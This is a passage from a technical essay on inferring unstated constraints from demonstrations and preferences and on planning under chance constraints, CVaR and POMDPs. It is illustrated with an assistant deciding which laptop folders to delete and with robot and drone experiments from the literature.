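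A ban that fits well may also cover more than the failure itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover all the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where it has already happened. A careful driver avoids the wall and also the last few metres in front of it, where the brakes can no longer stop the car. The inferred ban covers both, so its extent depends on the brakes. A ban learned from small cars is too narrow for a heavy truck, which needs more room to stop. The transfer Malik and colleagues report therefore depends on the new agent being about as able to recover from trouble as the old one.

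Similarly, a laptop user who drags videos to the recycle bin can restore them for weeks, so these deletions are weak evidence that the user would let an assistant erase files permanently.

Most later methods also need data about what lies beyond the demonstrations. Some collect it by letting an agent explore, which may mean breaking the unknown rule to learn it, and others use recordings that may contain violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its method fits a model of how the system moves near the demonstrated paths and uses it to generate nearby paths that would have earned more reward. The experts presumably had a reason not to take those paths, so the method treats them as synthetic examples of what is forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, this gave safer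 behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. The method depends on the experts being nearly optimal. If an expert didn't know about a better path, the method would wrongly treat that path as forbidden.

### A probability for each candidate rule

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm returns a list of constraints. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) instead infer a posterior distribution over constraints.

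A list of bans does not record how strong the evidence is that each remaining option is permitted. In the three-route example, suppose each route had a prior probability of 0.2 of being forbidden. After the ten trips, a ban on the shortcut is practically certain. With the shortcut gone, people free to use either remaining route would take the main road with probability 0.95 and the detour with probability 0.05, so a ban on the detour makes the ten trips 1.7 times as likely. The trips therefore raise the probability that the detour is banned from 0.20 to 0.29. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, with the stopping threshold they used, would ban only the shortcut. Its list would treat the main road and the detour alike, as permitted, although ten people have shown that the main road is allowed and nobody has shown that the detour is.

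Enforcing a 5% cap on violations requires this difference. An agent working from the list would use the detour freely, with a 29% risk of breaking a rule.

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that the Bayesian version can also learn from partial paths, and even from isolated pairs of a situation and an action. The traces a person leaves on a laptop are mostly isolated pairs of this kind, such as a folder emptied in March or a file moved in June. The method also works when demonstrators are imperfect and when actions have random outcomes. In their experiments, it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. They suggest using the posterior to decide which demonstration to request next and to find policies that work whichever constraint is real.

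Subramanian, Liu and colleagues note in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners like to know how confident they can be in an inferred constraint before they use it. But using a confidence estimate to discard doubtful constraints would be a mistake here. A rule with a 0.3 chance of being real fails any sensible test of confidence, yet an agent that breaks it has a 30% chance of violating a real constraint, which is six times a 5% cap.

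### Policies that are safe whatever the demonstrators wanted

The methods described so far require knowing the demonstrators' goals, because they infer limits from the shortcuts to those goals that the demonstrators didn't take. Lindner and colleagues drop that requirement. Their demonstrators may all have different, unknown goals, as long as every demonstrated policy stays within the same limits.

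The method, CoCoRL, summarises each policy by its expected totals on a set of measured features, with later steps counting for less. It assumes that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two policies both keep the average cost under a limit, then so does any mixture of them, because the cost of the mixture lies between their two costs. CoCoRL therefore takes all mixtures of the demonstrated policies as its safe set. A policy $\pi$ belongs to the set if some proportions $w_1$ to $w_k$, none negative and adding up to 1, give

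$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = w_1\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + \dots + w_k\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_k)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ is the list of feature totals, and $\pi_1$ to $\pi_k$ are the demonstrated policies. Given a new task, the agent looks for the best policy inside this set. The safety proof does not depend on the demonstrators' rewards, or even on their being good at their tasks.

Suppose one safe driver averages 100 km/h with a gap of 60 metres, and another averages 80 km/h with a gap of 40 metres. An average of 90 km/h with a gap of 50 metres is then in the safe set. An average of 80 km/h with a gap of 60 metres looks more careful than either driver's behaviour, but it is outside the set because the two demonstrations don't show which changes in speed or gap are dangerous. For instance, a rule against holding up traffic could permit both drivers' behaviour but forbid driving at 80 km/h with a 60-metre gap.

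This makes the method conservative, but no method could safely permit more on the same evidence. Lindner and colleagues show that, for any policy outside the set, some combination of hidden rewards and limits would make every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe. More varied demonstrations make the method less conservative. If the demonstrators act optimally, or nearly so, for a wide enough range of goals, the set eventually contains a best safe policy for every new goal drawn from the same range.

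In practice, the feature totals are estimated from recorded runs, so the guarantee depends on the amount of data and holds only with a stated confidence and margin of error. With five features, three hidden limits, 20 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formula gives about 17,700 runs from each demonstrator as enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no average cost exceeds its limit by more than 0.1, on a scale where the worst possible cost is 10. Fewer runs might be enough, but the figure suggests that a few weeks of data on one person's habits would fall far short of supporting such a guarantee.

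On the laptop, this conservatism would prevent the assistant from completing the task. If the user's past clean-ups had removed only caches and old builds, every mixture of those clean-ups would leave the videos and backup-old alone, so the assistant could free at most 35 GB.

### When comparisons hide how bad a violation is

People can also compare attempts at a task instead of demonstrating it, and the Bradley-Terry model turns those comparisons into numerical scores. The model has a weakness for inferring prohibitions because, as Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) point out in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, a comparison records which of two options is better but not by how much. For example, it treats "clipping a branch is worse than a clean drive" the same way as "hitting a pedestrian is worse than clipping a branch",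 even though the second difference is much more serious.

The person sorts demonstrations into a few groups (good, bad and very bad, for example) and states roughly how the gaps between the groups compare. Each feature of the environment then gets a yes-or-no variable for whether it is a constraint, and a penalty for violating it. The sampler flips one variable or adjusts one penalty at a time, much as PolicyWalk moves between reward functions, and it takes little compute because it never has to compute a new policy. The likelihood requires a better group to score above a worse one by a set margin, so severe violations get severe penalties. However, the algorithm returns only the most probable set of constraints and discards the probabilities that a cap would need.

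Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, examined how this weakness affects the policies an agent learns. Real safety costs tend to be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few runs have far higher costs than the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is often badly placed to avoid the next. Bradley-Terry models, however, tend to produce costs spread symmetrically around the middle.

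Suppose 90 of 100 runs cost 10 each and the other ten cost 200 each, so the average cost is 29, above the limit of 20. A learned cost function that assigns the ten bad runs a cost of 30 each still ranks every good run above every bad one and correctly classifies each run as safe or unsafe. But it puts the average at 12, so an agent trained against it would appear to be well within the limit.

Li and colleagues' remedy, PbCRL, changes the training of the cost function so that unsafe runs must score above the threshold by a fixed amount, which they call a dead zone. This pushes the bad runs further out and thickens the tail. They also reward the cost function for spreading its scores, since a nearly flat one gives the agent little to learn from. They tested it on six simulated robot tasks with five random seeds each, and every method that learned from preferences had a budget of 20,000 queries.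 The three navigation tasks, where a robot must reach targets without collisions, separate the methods most clearly:

| Average true cost | Limit | True costs known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 4.26 |

The plain Bradley-Terry agent exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%. On the three walking and running tasks it was much closer, and on one of them it stayed within the limit. RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost, was so cautious that it earned little reward. On the Goal task it earned 5.78 points, against 23.41 for PbCRL. PbCRL's caution reduced its score only slightly on Goal and Button, but on Push it earned a third less than the agent that was given the true costs.

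The comparisons in these robot tests came from the true costs, not from people, and contained no errors. Careless annotators therefore can't explain the overshoot, and real annotators might well make it worse. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone makes the tail heavier, but they don't prove that the resulting tail is correct. The width of the dead zone also has to be chosen carefully. A setting of 0.1 was too small to help much, 1 worked well, and 2 made the agent overcautious. Once the agent's training begins, PbCRL adjusts the width so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share labelled unsafe.

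Even a perfect result here would concern only the average. An average cost of 18.5 could come from nearly every run having a mild cost or from a few runs being disastrous. Developers of language models use much the same kind of comparisons to train cost models, which are learned functions that score how harmful an output is.

### Rules that many users share

One user rarely supplies 20,000 comparisons. A large group can, but its members want different things. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) assume that each person's judgments come from a personal goal plus a safety penalty that everyone shares. They try to recover the penalty without anyone having labelled it.

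A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns the consensus if the penalty for unsafe steps is large enough. Lin and Brown prove that when the penalty for one unsafe step is more than twice the most a person could gain or lose over a whole run, every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and with unlimited data the model ranks them the same way. But the model also learns the goals of whoever contributed the most data. Once one group's share passes a threshold, which is between half and nearly all of the data depending on the mix of preferences, the model orders all runs exactly as that group would. Adding such a model to the reward for a new task biases the agent towards the majority's goals from earlier tasks.

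Their alternative is to combine behaviours instead of reward models. An encoder sorts the comparisons by inferred type of user, and the system learns a policy for each type. For a new task, a higher-level policy, trained only on that task's reward, selects which of these policies to use at each moment. Each of them was learned from people who avoid unsafe steps, so switching between them should avoid unsafe steps too.

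In six simulated environments, with three seeds each, the two versions of the method had on average 2% and 3% of the safety cost of an agent trained on the task reward alone. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method that had access to the true safety signal. Adding the crowd's reward model to the task reward with equal weights was nearly as safe, at 5%, but earned only 82%. The gap widened when one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others. One version did worse than its average in one environment, Reach, where it had 17% of the safety cost of the agent trained on the task reward alone.

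All the users were simulated and agreed perfectly about safety. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, the safety cost rose while the task reward hardly changed, so an operator watching only task performance wouldn't notice the problem. The method also produces a policy without listing rules or giving their probabilities, so there is nothing to compare with a 5% cap.

In the laptop example, an agent could learn from a crowd of users that people don't want to lose the only copy of anything. The crowd can't tell it whether this user's backup-old folder is an only copy, but can supply a prior, such as the share of users who turned out to want a folder with a name like that.

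### The four probabilities for the laptop

The assistant now needs a probability that each item is protected, meaning that the user wants it kept. It considers the items one at a time. All the numbers are assumptions for the example.

Half of all users want their videos kept, so the prior is 0.5. This user once deleted some of the videos. Someone who wanted the collection protected would do that with probability 0.05, and someone who didn't would do it with probability 0.45:

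$$P(\text{videos protected} \mid D) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.45} = 0.10$$

For backup-old the prior is 0.2. The user has left it alone, which has probability 0.95 if it is protected and 0.55 if it isn't, since people also ignore folders they don't care about:

$$P(\text{backup-old protected} \mid D) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.55} \approx 0.30$$

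The caches get 0.01 and the old builds 0.03, taken as given.

| Item | Size | Prior | Evidence | Probability protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caches | 15 GB | – | – | 0.01 |
| Old builds | 20 GB | – | – | 0.03 |
| Videos | 30 GB | 0.5 | The user deleted some | 0.10 |
| Backup-old | 60 GB | 0.2 | The user left it alone | 0.30 |

The deletion divided the odds for the videos by nine. Leaving backup-old alone multiplied its odds by only 1.7, for the same reason that the lack of people taking the detour was weak evidence about the detour.

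The result for the videos depends on reading the old deletion as a sign of indifference. Some people delete videos from a collection because they care about it, and they want to keep the ones that remain. If both kinds of user were equally likely to have deleted a few videos, the probability would have stayed at 0.5.

Working item by item also drops the earlier assumption that the user wants to keep at least one of the four. Keeping none becomes a sixteenth possibility, with a probability of about 0.60 if the items are independent. If the user had said that at least one of the four mattered, that alone would have raised the probability that they want to keep backup-old from 0.30 to about 0.76, and the videos from 0.10 to about 0.25.

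Without such a remark, the empty list is by far the most probable of the sixteen lists. An assistant that kept only its best guess would conclude that nothing is protected and could delete all 125 GB, which would have a 40% chance of destroying something the user wanted.

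## Planning under a cap on the probability of violation

To choose a plan between deleting all four items and deleting none, the assistant needs a rule for how much risk a gain can justify, and the common rules differ.

### The cap and its rivals

Chance constraints come from operations research. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced them in 1959 for decisions that have to come before all the facts are in, such as how much a factory should produce before anyone knows the demand. Written so that the size of a violation shows, the cap from the general form is

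$$P\big(g(\pi,\omega) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $\omega$ is everything the planner doesn't know, and $g(\pi,\omega)$ is how far the plan $\pi$ exceeds the limit if $\omega$ is the truth. In the laptop example, $\omega$ is the keep-list and $g$ counts the protected items the plan deletes.

A penalty subtracts points for each violation and sets no limit, while an expected-cost constraint limits the average of $g$.

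Suppose an assistant can tidy a photo library in two ways. The first has a 4% chance of losing 100 photos, an average loss of four. The second has a 40% chance of losing one photo, an average loss of 0.4. A limit of one lost photo on average allows only the second method, while a 5% cap on the probability of losing any photos allows only the first. The right constraint depends on whether the user cares about how many photos are lost or only about whether any are.

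The two kinds of constraint are therefore "not equivalent" (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*), but a limit on the average number of violations can imply a cap on the probability of any violation. If the expected number of unsafe steps in a task is at most 0.05, the chance of a violation is at most 5%, because every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step. A 5% cap on the probability doesn't imply the same limit on the average. A robot that falls over in 4% of its runs and then lies on the floor for 50 unsafe steps meets the cap, but it averages two unsafe steps per run, 40 times the limit on the average.

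Mestres and colleagues wanted to cap the probability of violation, but they trained their robots with a constraint on an average instead. They found that training directly on the cap tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives the learner only a single yes or no for a whole run.

### The capped plan for the laptop

With independent risks, the chance that a plan deletes nothing protected is the product of the chances for each item. Deleting the caches and the old builds has a risk of

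$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.97 = 3.97\%$$

Any plan that deletes the videos has a risk of at least 10%, and any plan that deletes backup-old has a risk of at least 30%. Under a 5% cap, the best plan is to delete the caches and old builds, which frees 35 GB. The assistant should tell the user that this is 5 GB less than they asked for.

With a penalty, the assistant decides on each item separately, deleting it when the space freed exceeds the penalty times the probability that the item is protected. The videos take up 30 GB and have a 0.10 probability of being protected, so the assistant deletes them if the penalty is below 300 GB.

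| Penalty per wrongly deleted item | What the assistant deletes | Space freed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 GB | All four items | 125 GB | 39.5% |
| 200 to 300 GB | Everything except backup-old | 65 GB | 13.6% |
| 300 to 667 GB | Caches and old builds | 35 GB | 3.97% |
| 667 to 1,500 GB | Caches | 15 GB | 1% |
| Above 1,500 GB | Nothing | 0 GB | 0% |

The planner still deletes all four items with a penalty of 100 GB for each wrong deletion, even though that is more than the size of the largest folder on the list. A penalty between 300 and 667 GB produces the same plan as a cap from 3.97% to just under 10.9%, so neither number has to be precise. But a penalty has to be chosen in gigabytes, and few users could say how many gigabytes a lost folder is worth to them. The figure would also need revising whenever the disk held something larger.

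Some plans that are best under a cap are not best under any penalty. With a cap of 12%, the best plan is to delete the caches and videos, which frees 45 GB at a risk of 10.9%. Any penalty low enough to make the videos worth deleting also makes the old builds worth deleting, and deleting all three would exceed the cap. But penalties can vary by item, so a developer can set higher ones for irreplaceable things. The cap doesn't reflect such differences unless someone writes a separate constraint for them.

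Mestres and colleagues encountered the problem of choosing a penalty in their own training runs. In one task, a humanoid robot had to learn to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres. With the right penalty weight, the trained agent was about as safe and capable as one trained with their constrained method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. In a second task, steering a small drone around obstacles, larger penalties made training unstable, although the team concedes that more careful tuning might have helped.

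At each update, Mestres and colleagues' constrained method searches the steps that keep the estimated violation under control for the one closest to the step that would most improve the reward. A proof shows that violations stay small throughout training, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. For a small neural network with 100,000 adjustable numbers, with the formula's bounds on individual estimates set to 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure per update, the formula requires about two billion practice runs before every update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe the guarantee as loose compared with the safety they observed, so the evidence that the method works is the measured violation rate rather than the proof.

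### One item or all of them, one step or the whole task

A *single* chance constraint caps the chance of violating one limit, and a *joint* one caps the chance of violating any of several. Suppose the laptop also held a folder of old installers with a 2% chance of being protected. The caches, old builds and installers would each pass a 5% cap. Together their risk is 5.9%, so a joint 5% cap rules out deleting all three. A user who asks an assistant not to delete anything they want kept means the joint version.

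The same distinction applies over time. An agent that takes 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation, has a

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

chance of at least one. A developer who reports a 1% risk per action and a user who hears a 1% risk per job are talking about very different systems.

The simplest way to enforce a whole-task cap is to divide it among the steps. Limiting the chance of violation to 0.05% at each of 100 steps keeps the total at or below 5%, because the chance that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. This *union bound* holds even when errors are correlated, but it can make the per-step limits much stricter than necessary. If a single hidden cause would trigger all 100 violations, a 1% risk at each step means only a 1% risk for the whole task.

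A planner can waste less by treating the cap as a budget and keeping accounts. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, define risk as the probability of ever reaching a failure state and update the permitted risk after every action. Suppose one action earns a point but has a 50% chance of ending in failure, another stops the task safely, and the cap is 60%. Taking the risky action once uses up 0.5 of the budget. The agent survives half the time, and the remaining 0.1 applies only to that half, so its cap from then on is 0.2:

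$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

An agent that reset its cap to 60% at each step would find the risky action permissible every time, keep taking it, and almost certainly fail.

After surviving once, the agent can't take the risky action again with certainty, but it can take it with probability 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Brázdil and colleagues allow this kind of randomisation because randomised policies can achieve strictly more under a cap than deterministic ones. On the laptop, the capped plan leaves about one percentage point of risk unused. The assistant could use it by also deleting the videos with probability 0.107, which raises the expected space freed by about 3 GB and brings the total risk to exactly 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but I doubt many users would accept it as a reason for deleting their videos.

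Sometimes no policy meets the cap. An aircraft already on a collision course, for example, has no safe option comparable to leaving the disk alone. In that case, Brázdil and colleagues look for the policy with the lowest risk and break ties by highest payoff. Their algorithm searches a tree of possible futures and uses a learned predictor to estimate payoff and risk beyond the edge of the tree. It handled problems with about 6.5 million states, whereas the largest benchmark reported for an earlier method with formal guarantees had 752. The algorithm can work at that scale because of the learned predictor, but the predictor also leaves it without a formal guarantee.

 

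### Turning a probability into a condition a solver can check

There are 16 plans for the laptop, so the assistant can compute the risk of each one. Most planning problems have far too many plans for that, so the planner needs a condition it can use while it searches.

The calculation is easiest when the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. Suppose a user scores a plan by multiplying each of its features by a preference weight and adding up the results. The features form a vector $\varphi$, and the weights $w$ are uncertain, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score $w \cdot \varphi$ is then also normal, with mean $\mu \cdot \varphi$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\varphi^\top \Sigma \varphi}$. The constraint is that the score reaches a minimum $b$ with high probability:

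$$P(w \cdot \varphi \ge b) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the score into a standard normal variable. That variable stays above $-z$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $z$ is the $1-\varepsilon$ quantile of the standard normal distribution. The constraint therefore holds exactly when $b$ lies at least $z$ standard deviations below the mean:

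$$\mu \cdot \varphi - z\sqrt{\varphi^\top \Sigma \varphi} \ge b$$

The constraint now uses the average score minus a safety margin instead of a probability. The margin grows with the uncertainty about whatever the plan relies on. The value of $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% cap and 2.326 for a 1% cap.

Suppose a travel assistant is considering a hotel rated 3 for quiet and 1 for location. The user's weights on these ratings have means of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.25 and 1, and an acceptable hotel needs a weighted total of at least 4. This hotel's total has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.80. With a 5% cap, the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations is 4.03, so the hotel just passes. It fails with a 1% cap, because subtracting 2.326 standard deviations gives 2.81.

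This calculation treats the two weights as independent. If their covariance is 0.3, meaning that people who care less than expected about quiet also tend to care less about location, the standard deviation rises to 2.25. The left side then falls to 3.30, so the hotel fails even the 5% cap, though an assistant that stored only a variance for each preference would have booked it.

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the feature vectors that satisfy the condition form a *convex* set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable vectors is also acceptable. Standard solvers handle such sets efficiently, even with thousands of features.

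The formula assumes a bell curve and depends most on its far tail, where data is scarcest. If only the mean and covariance are reliable, a planner can replace $z$ with $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, which is large enough for every distribution with that mean and covariance. For a 5% cap this is 4.36 instead of 1.645, and the left side of the formula for the hotel drops to about −0.9. Some beliefs don't resemble a bell curve at all, such as those about the keep-list, which is a set of yes-or-no facts.

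#### Sampling the constraints

The *scenario approach* works with any distribution. The planner draws $N$ samples of the unknown quantities and looks for the best plan that satisfies the constraint in every sample. The samples can come from a model or from recorded observations, and with recorded observations the planner doesn't need to specify a distribution.

Suppose an assistant must reserve disk space for an update of unknown size. It looks at 135 past updates of the same kind and reserves enough for the largest. This leaves more than a 5% chance of running short only if none of the 135 updates was among the largest 5% of sizes, which has probability at most $0.95^{135}$, or about 0.001. Like the earlier guarantee about training data, this one has two numbers, here $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.001$.

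With $d$ adjustable quantities in the plan instead of one, a sufficient number of samples is

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\right)$$

For ten quantities, a 5% violation rate and a one-in-a-million chance of an unlucky sample, this gives 953 samples. Greater confidence requires few additional samples because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of samples.

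The bound requires the objective and each sampled constraint to be convex in the plan. In a convex problem with $d$ adjustable quantities, at most $d$ of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and removing all the others wouldn't change it. A plan that depends on so few samples can't be overfitted to the whole sample. Without convexity, the plan may depend on hundreds of samples, and this argument fails.

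Deleting a folder is a yes-or-no choice, so the laptop problem isn't convex. With only 16 plans, a cruder argument works. A plan with more than 5% risk passes all $N$ samples with probability below $0.95^N$, so 189 samples keep the chance that any such plan passes below 0.001. But this test also rejects good plans. Deleting the caches and old builds carries a 3.97% risk, which is within the cap, yet that plan has a 99.95% chance of failing at least one of the 189 samples. About 85% of the time, the assistant would delete nothing.

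Requiring a plan to satisfy every sample is far stricter than requiring it to satisfy 95% of them. In one variant, the planner can discard some samples but must start with more.

#### Averaging the worst cases

*CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, is the average outcome within the worst stated fraction of cases. If $L$ measures how far a plan oversteps its limit, the requirement

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L) \le 0$$

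says that the worst $\varepsilon$ of cases must be acceptable on average. It implies the chance constraint. If more than 5% of cases overstepped the limit, the worst 5% would consist entirely of violations, and their average would be above zero.

The reason to use it is computational. CVaR equals the smallest value, over all numbers $t$, of

$$t + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - t,\, 0)\big]$$

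This expression is convex in the plan whenever $L$ is, while the probability of a violation usually isn't. A solver can adjust $t$ and the plan together.

The CVaR constraint is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces, and it depends on the size of a violation as well as its probability. Suppose a plan leaves 10 GB to spare in 96% of cases and falls 50 GB short in the other 4%. It meets a 5% chance constraint. But its worst 5% of cases, made up of the 4% that fall short and 1% that don't, average 38 GB short, so it fails the CVaR constraint. If the shortfall were only 2 GB, those cases would average 0.4 GB to spare and the plan would pass. When the uncertainty is normally distributed, the only effect of switching from a 5% chance constraint to CVaR is to raise the multiplier on the standard deviation from 1.645 to 2.06.

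CVaR therefore answers the complaint that a cap counts one lost photo the same as ten years of them, but only when violations have sizes. If $L$ is just 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the requirement permits no risk at all. (Planners also use percentiles and CVaR in the objective, to guard against a wrongly written reward.)

### Capping the risk when the limits come from demonstrations

In the systems described so far, someone supplies the probabilities. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) infer them from behaviour and use them to plan, so their work is one of the closest matches to the general form.

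Their robot watches an expert avoid obstacles it can't see and assumes that each demonstration is close to the best available path in its neighbourhood. It then finds every arrangement of obstacles that would make this true. If the expert detours around a space that looks empty, there must be an obstacle there, but the robot may not be able to tell how far it extends. Chou and colleagues describe the unsafe region as a union of boxes. They prove that the set of obstacles consistent with the demonstrations is then also a union of boxes, and that their algorithm finds all of it in finite time.

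A demonstration counts as equally likely under every obstacle consistent with it and impossible under the rest, so Bayes' rule only removes the inconsistent obstacles from the prior. This is cruder than the exponential choice model, because a demonstration can rule obstacles out but can't show that one remaining obstacle explains the behaviour better than another.

The planner then minimises its objective over paths that are safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under the posterior. Computing that probability exactly is intractable in general, because the set of hypotheses under which a path is safe can have an irregular shape. Chou and colleagues have the planner pack non-overlapping boxes into that set. With a uniform prior, the probability of safety is at least the share of the total volume that the boxes cover. A single optimisation finds both the path and the boxes, so the planner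 chooses which possible obstacles to avoid while choosing where to go. Any path it returns is guaranteed to meet the cap under the posterior, but may not be optimal.

In one simulated test, a quadrotor drone carries a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size, after a single demonstration. No path respects every possible limit and still arrives in time. The drone climbs over every place the obstacle could be, which risks exceeding its unknown thrust limit, and it has contingency plans ready in case it does. Chou and colleagues then drew true limits at random and counted the violations:

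| Planner | Average violations |
|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | 0.54 |
| Scenario approach, adding samples until no plan fits | 1.30 |
| Optimistic, avoiding only what is certainly unsafe | 9.10 |

The scenario planner enforces whichever samples it draws first, while the planner that uses the whole posterior can choose the hypotheses that are easiest to satisfy.

Excessive caution also led to higher-cost paths. In a maze where the drone could sense obstacles within two metres, a planner that accepted only guaranteed-safe paths had a cost of 6.29, while Chou and colleagues' method averaged 1.28.

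Both evaluations drew the true limits from the planner's own posterior, so they show that it plans well given that posterior but don't test whether the posterior is accurate. Neither evaluation held the drone to a cap fixed in advance. The planner minimised the risk in the first and the ratio of cost to probability of safety in the second.

A third test, with a robot arm, shows how the system can recover when its beliefs are wrong. It had learned about a shelf from two demonstrations and planned a path around it, but the arm hit a box that neither demonstration had revealed. The system detected that no single box-shaped obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so it added a second box to its hypotheses and replanned. The arm reached the goal after moving 8.19 radians, compared with 143.31 for an optimistic planner that tried one route after another. This recovery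 depended on a collision that the arm could detect and survive, and an assistant that deletes the wrong folder may get no such signal.

#### Beliefs over whole instructions

Obstacles limit where a robot may be at any moment, but many instructions concern order and timing, such as "put the plate down before the bowl" or "never touch the cup". *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such instructions. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, start from a probability distribution over temporal-logic formulas, which a robot can infer from demonstrations, and ask what it means to satisfy such a distribution.

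Shah, Li and Shah give four options for a robot that is uncertain which formula to satisfy. It can follow the most probable formula, satisfy as many formulas as possible, or weight each formula by its probability. It can also use a chance-constrained version, which keeps the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches $1-\varepsilon$ and ignores the rest. Under each option, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once the state records progress on each formula. They demonstrated the approach with a robot that set a dinner table.

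Selecting formulas by probability alone can impose harder constraints than the cap requires. Suppose five formulas have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. With a 5% cap, this rule keeps the first four and drops the last. If the formula with probability 0.04 is very hard to satisfy and the one with 0.03 is easy, it would be better to drop the harder one, which still leaves a total probability of 0.96. The planner of Chou and colleagues can do this because it chooses the formulas and the path together.

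### When the agent learns more along the way

An assistant that can open a folder before deciding whether to delete it doesn't have to commit to a plan at the start. The usual model for this problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the true state and acts on a belief about it that it updates after each observation. The hidden state can include a user's keep-list.

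Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, plan in this setting under a cap on the chance that the whole task ever fails. The planner grows a tree of possible futures. For each action it keeps two running averages, the expected reward and the probability of failure. If an action has probability $p$ of causing failure at once and $p'$ of leading to failure later, the two combine as

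$$p + (1-p)\,p'$$

A neural network trained on earlier episodes estimates $p'$ at the leaves of the tree. The planner explores promising actions whose failure probability is below a threshold.

The unusual part is that the threshold moves. It starts at the target and rises when the action just explored looks riskier than the threshold allows. Otherwise it falls by a much smaller amount. With a 1% target, the upward steps are 99 times as large as the downward ones. When the planner selects an action, it never uses a threshold below the target, so the adjustment can only make it more permissive. That sounds reckless, but the version with a fixed threshold did worse in all three test problems:

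| Task | Target failure rate | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one's position from noisy readings | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5% | 69% |

Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold isn't adjusted for how the planner's actions turn out, and can be too strict or too loose. If it is too strict, the search may have no permissible action. The failures of the fixed version show that a planner's behaviour can still exceed a cap that is written into the planner.

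Each figure reported for ConstrainedZero comes from 100 simulated episodes and doesn't guarantee that the system will meet its target. Moss and colleagues warn that adjusting the threshold can cause deviations from that target. A system with a true failure rate of 4% would fail at most once in 100 episodes about 9% of the time, so the first row is weak evidence for a rate as low as 1%. The formula for combining $p$ and $p'$ also treats failing now and failing later as independent, which is doubtful when both could result from the same mistaken belief.

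Moss and colleagues compared ConstrainedZero with a similar planner that used penalties between 10 and 1,000. ConstrainedZero balanced reward and failure better than that planner did at any penalty they tried. The penalty-based planner also performed well, but only after a sweep to find the right penalty.

Even a planner that meets its cap exactly can act in a way the user wouldn't accept. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that a chance constraint averages over everything the agent might observe later. Suppose the assistant will inspect a folder before deleting it. Nine times out of ten, the inspection shows that the folder is a duplicate. The other time, there is still a 40% chance that the folder is the only copy. A plan to inspect the folder and delete it regardless of the result has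 a risk of 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, so it meets a 5% cap. Yet one time in ten, the assistant will delete a folder that it knows has a 40% chance of being the only copy.

Some planners reduce the problem by enforcing the cap again from each later belief. Zhitnikov and Indelman instead set two thresholds. The first is the minimum probability of safety that the agent's belief must give at every step, and the second is the minimum probability that the observations will lead to a sequence of beliefs that all meet the first. If both thresholds are 95%, the plan to inspect and then delete whatever the result fails, because one inspection in ten leaves the probability of safety at 60%. In their simulations, planners using this constraint ran much faster than a chance-constrained baseline and performed the same on collisions.

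### Who checks the cap

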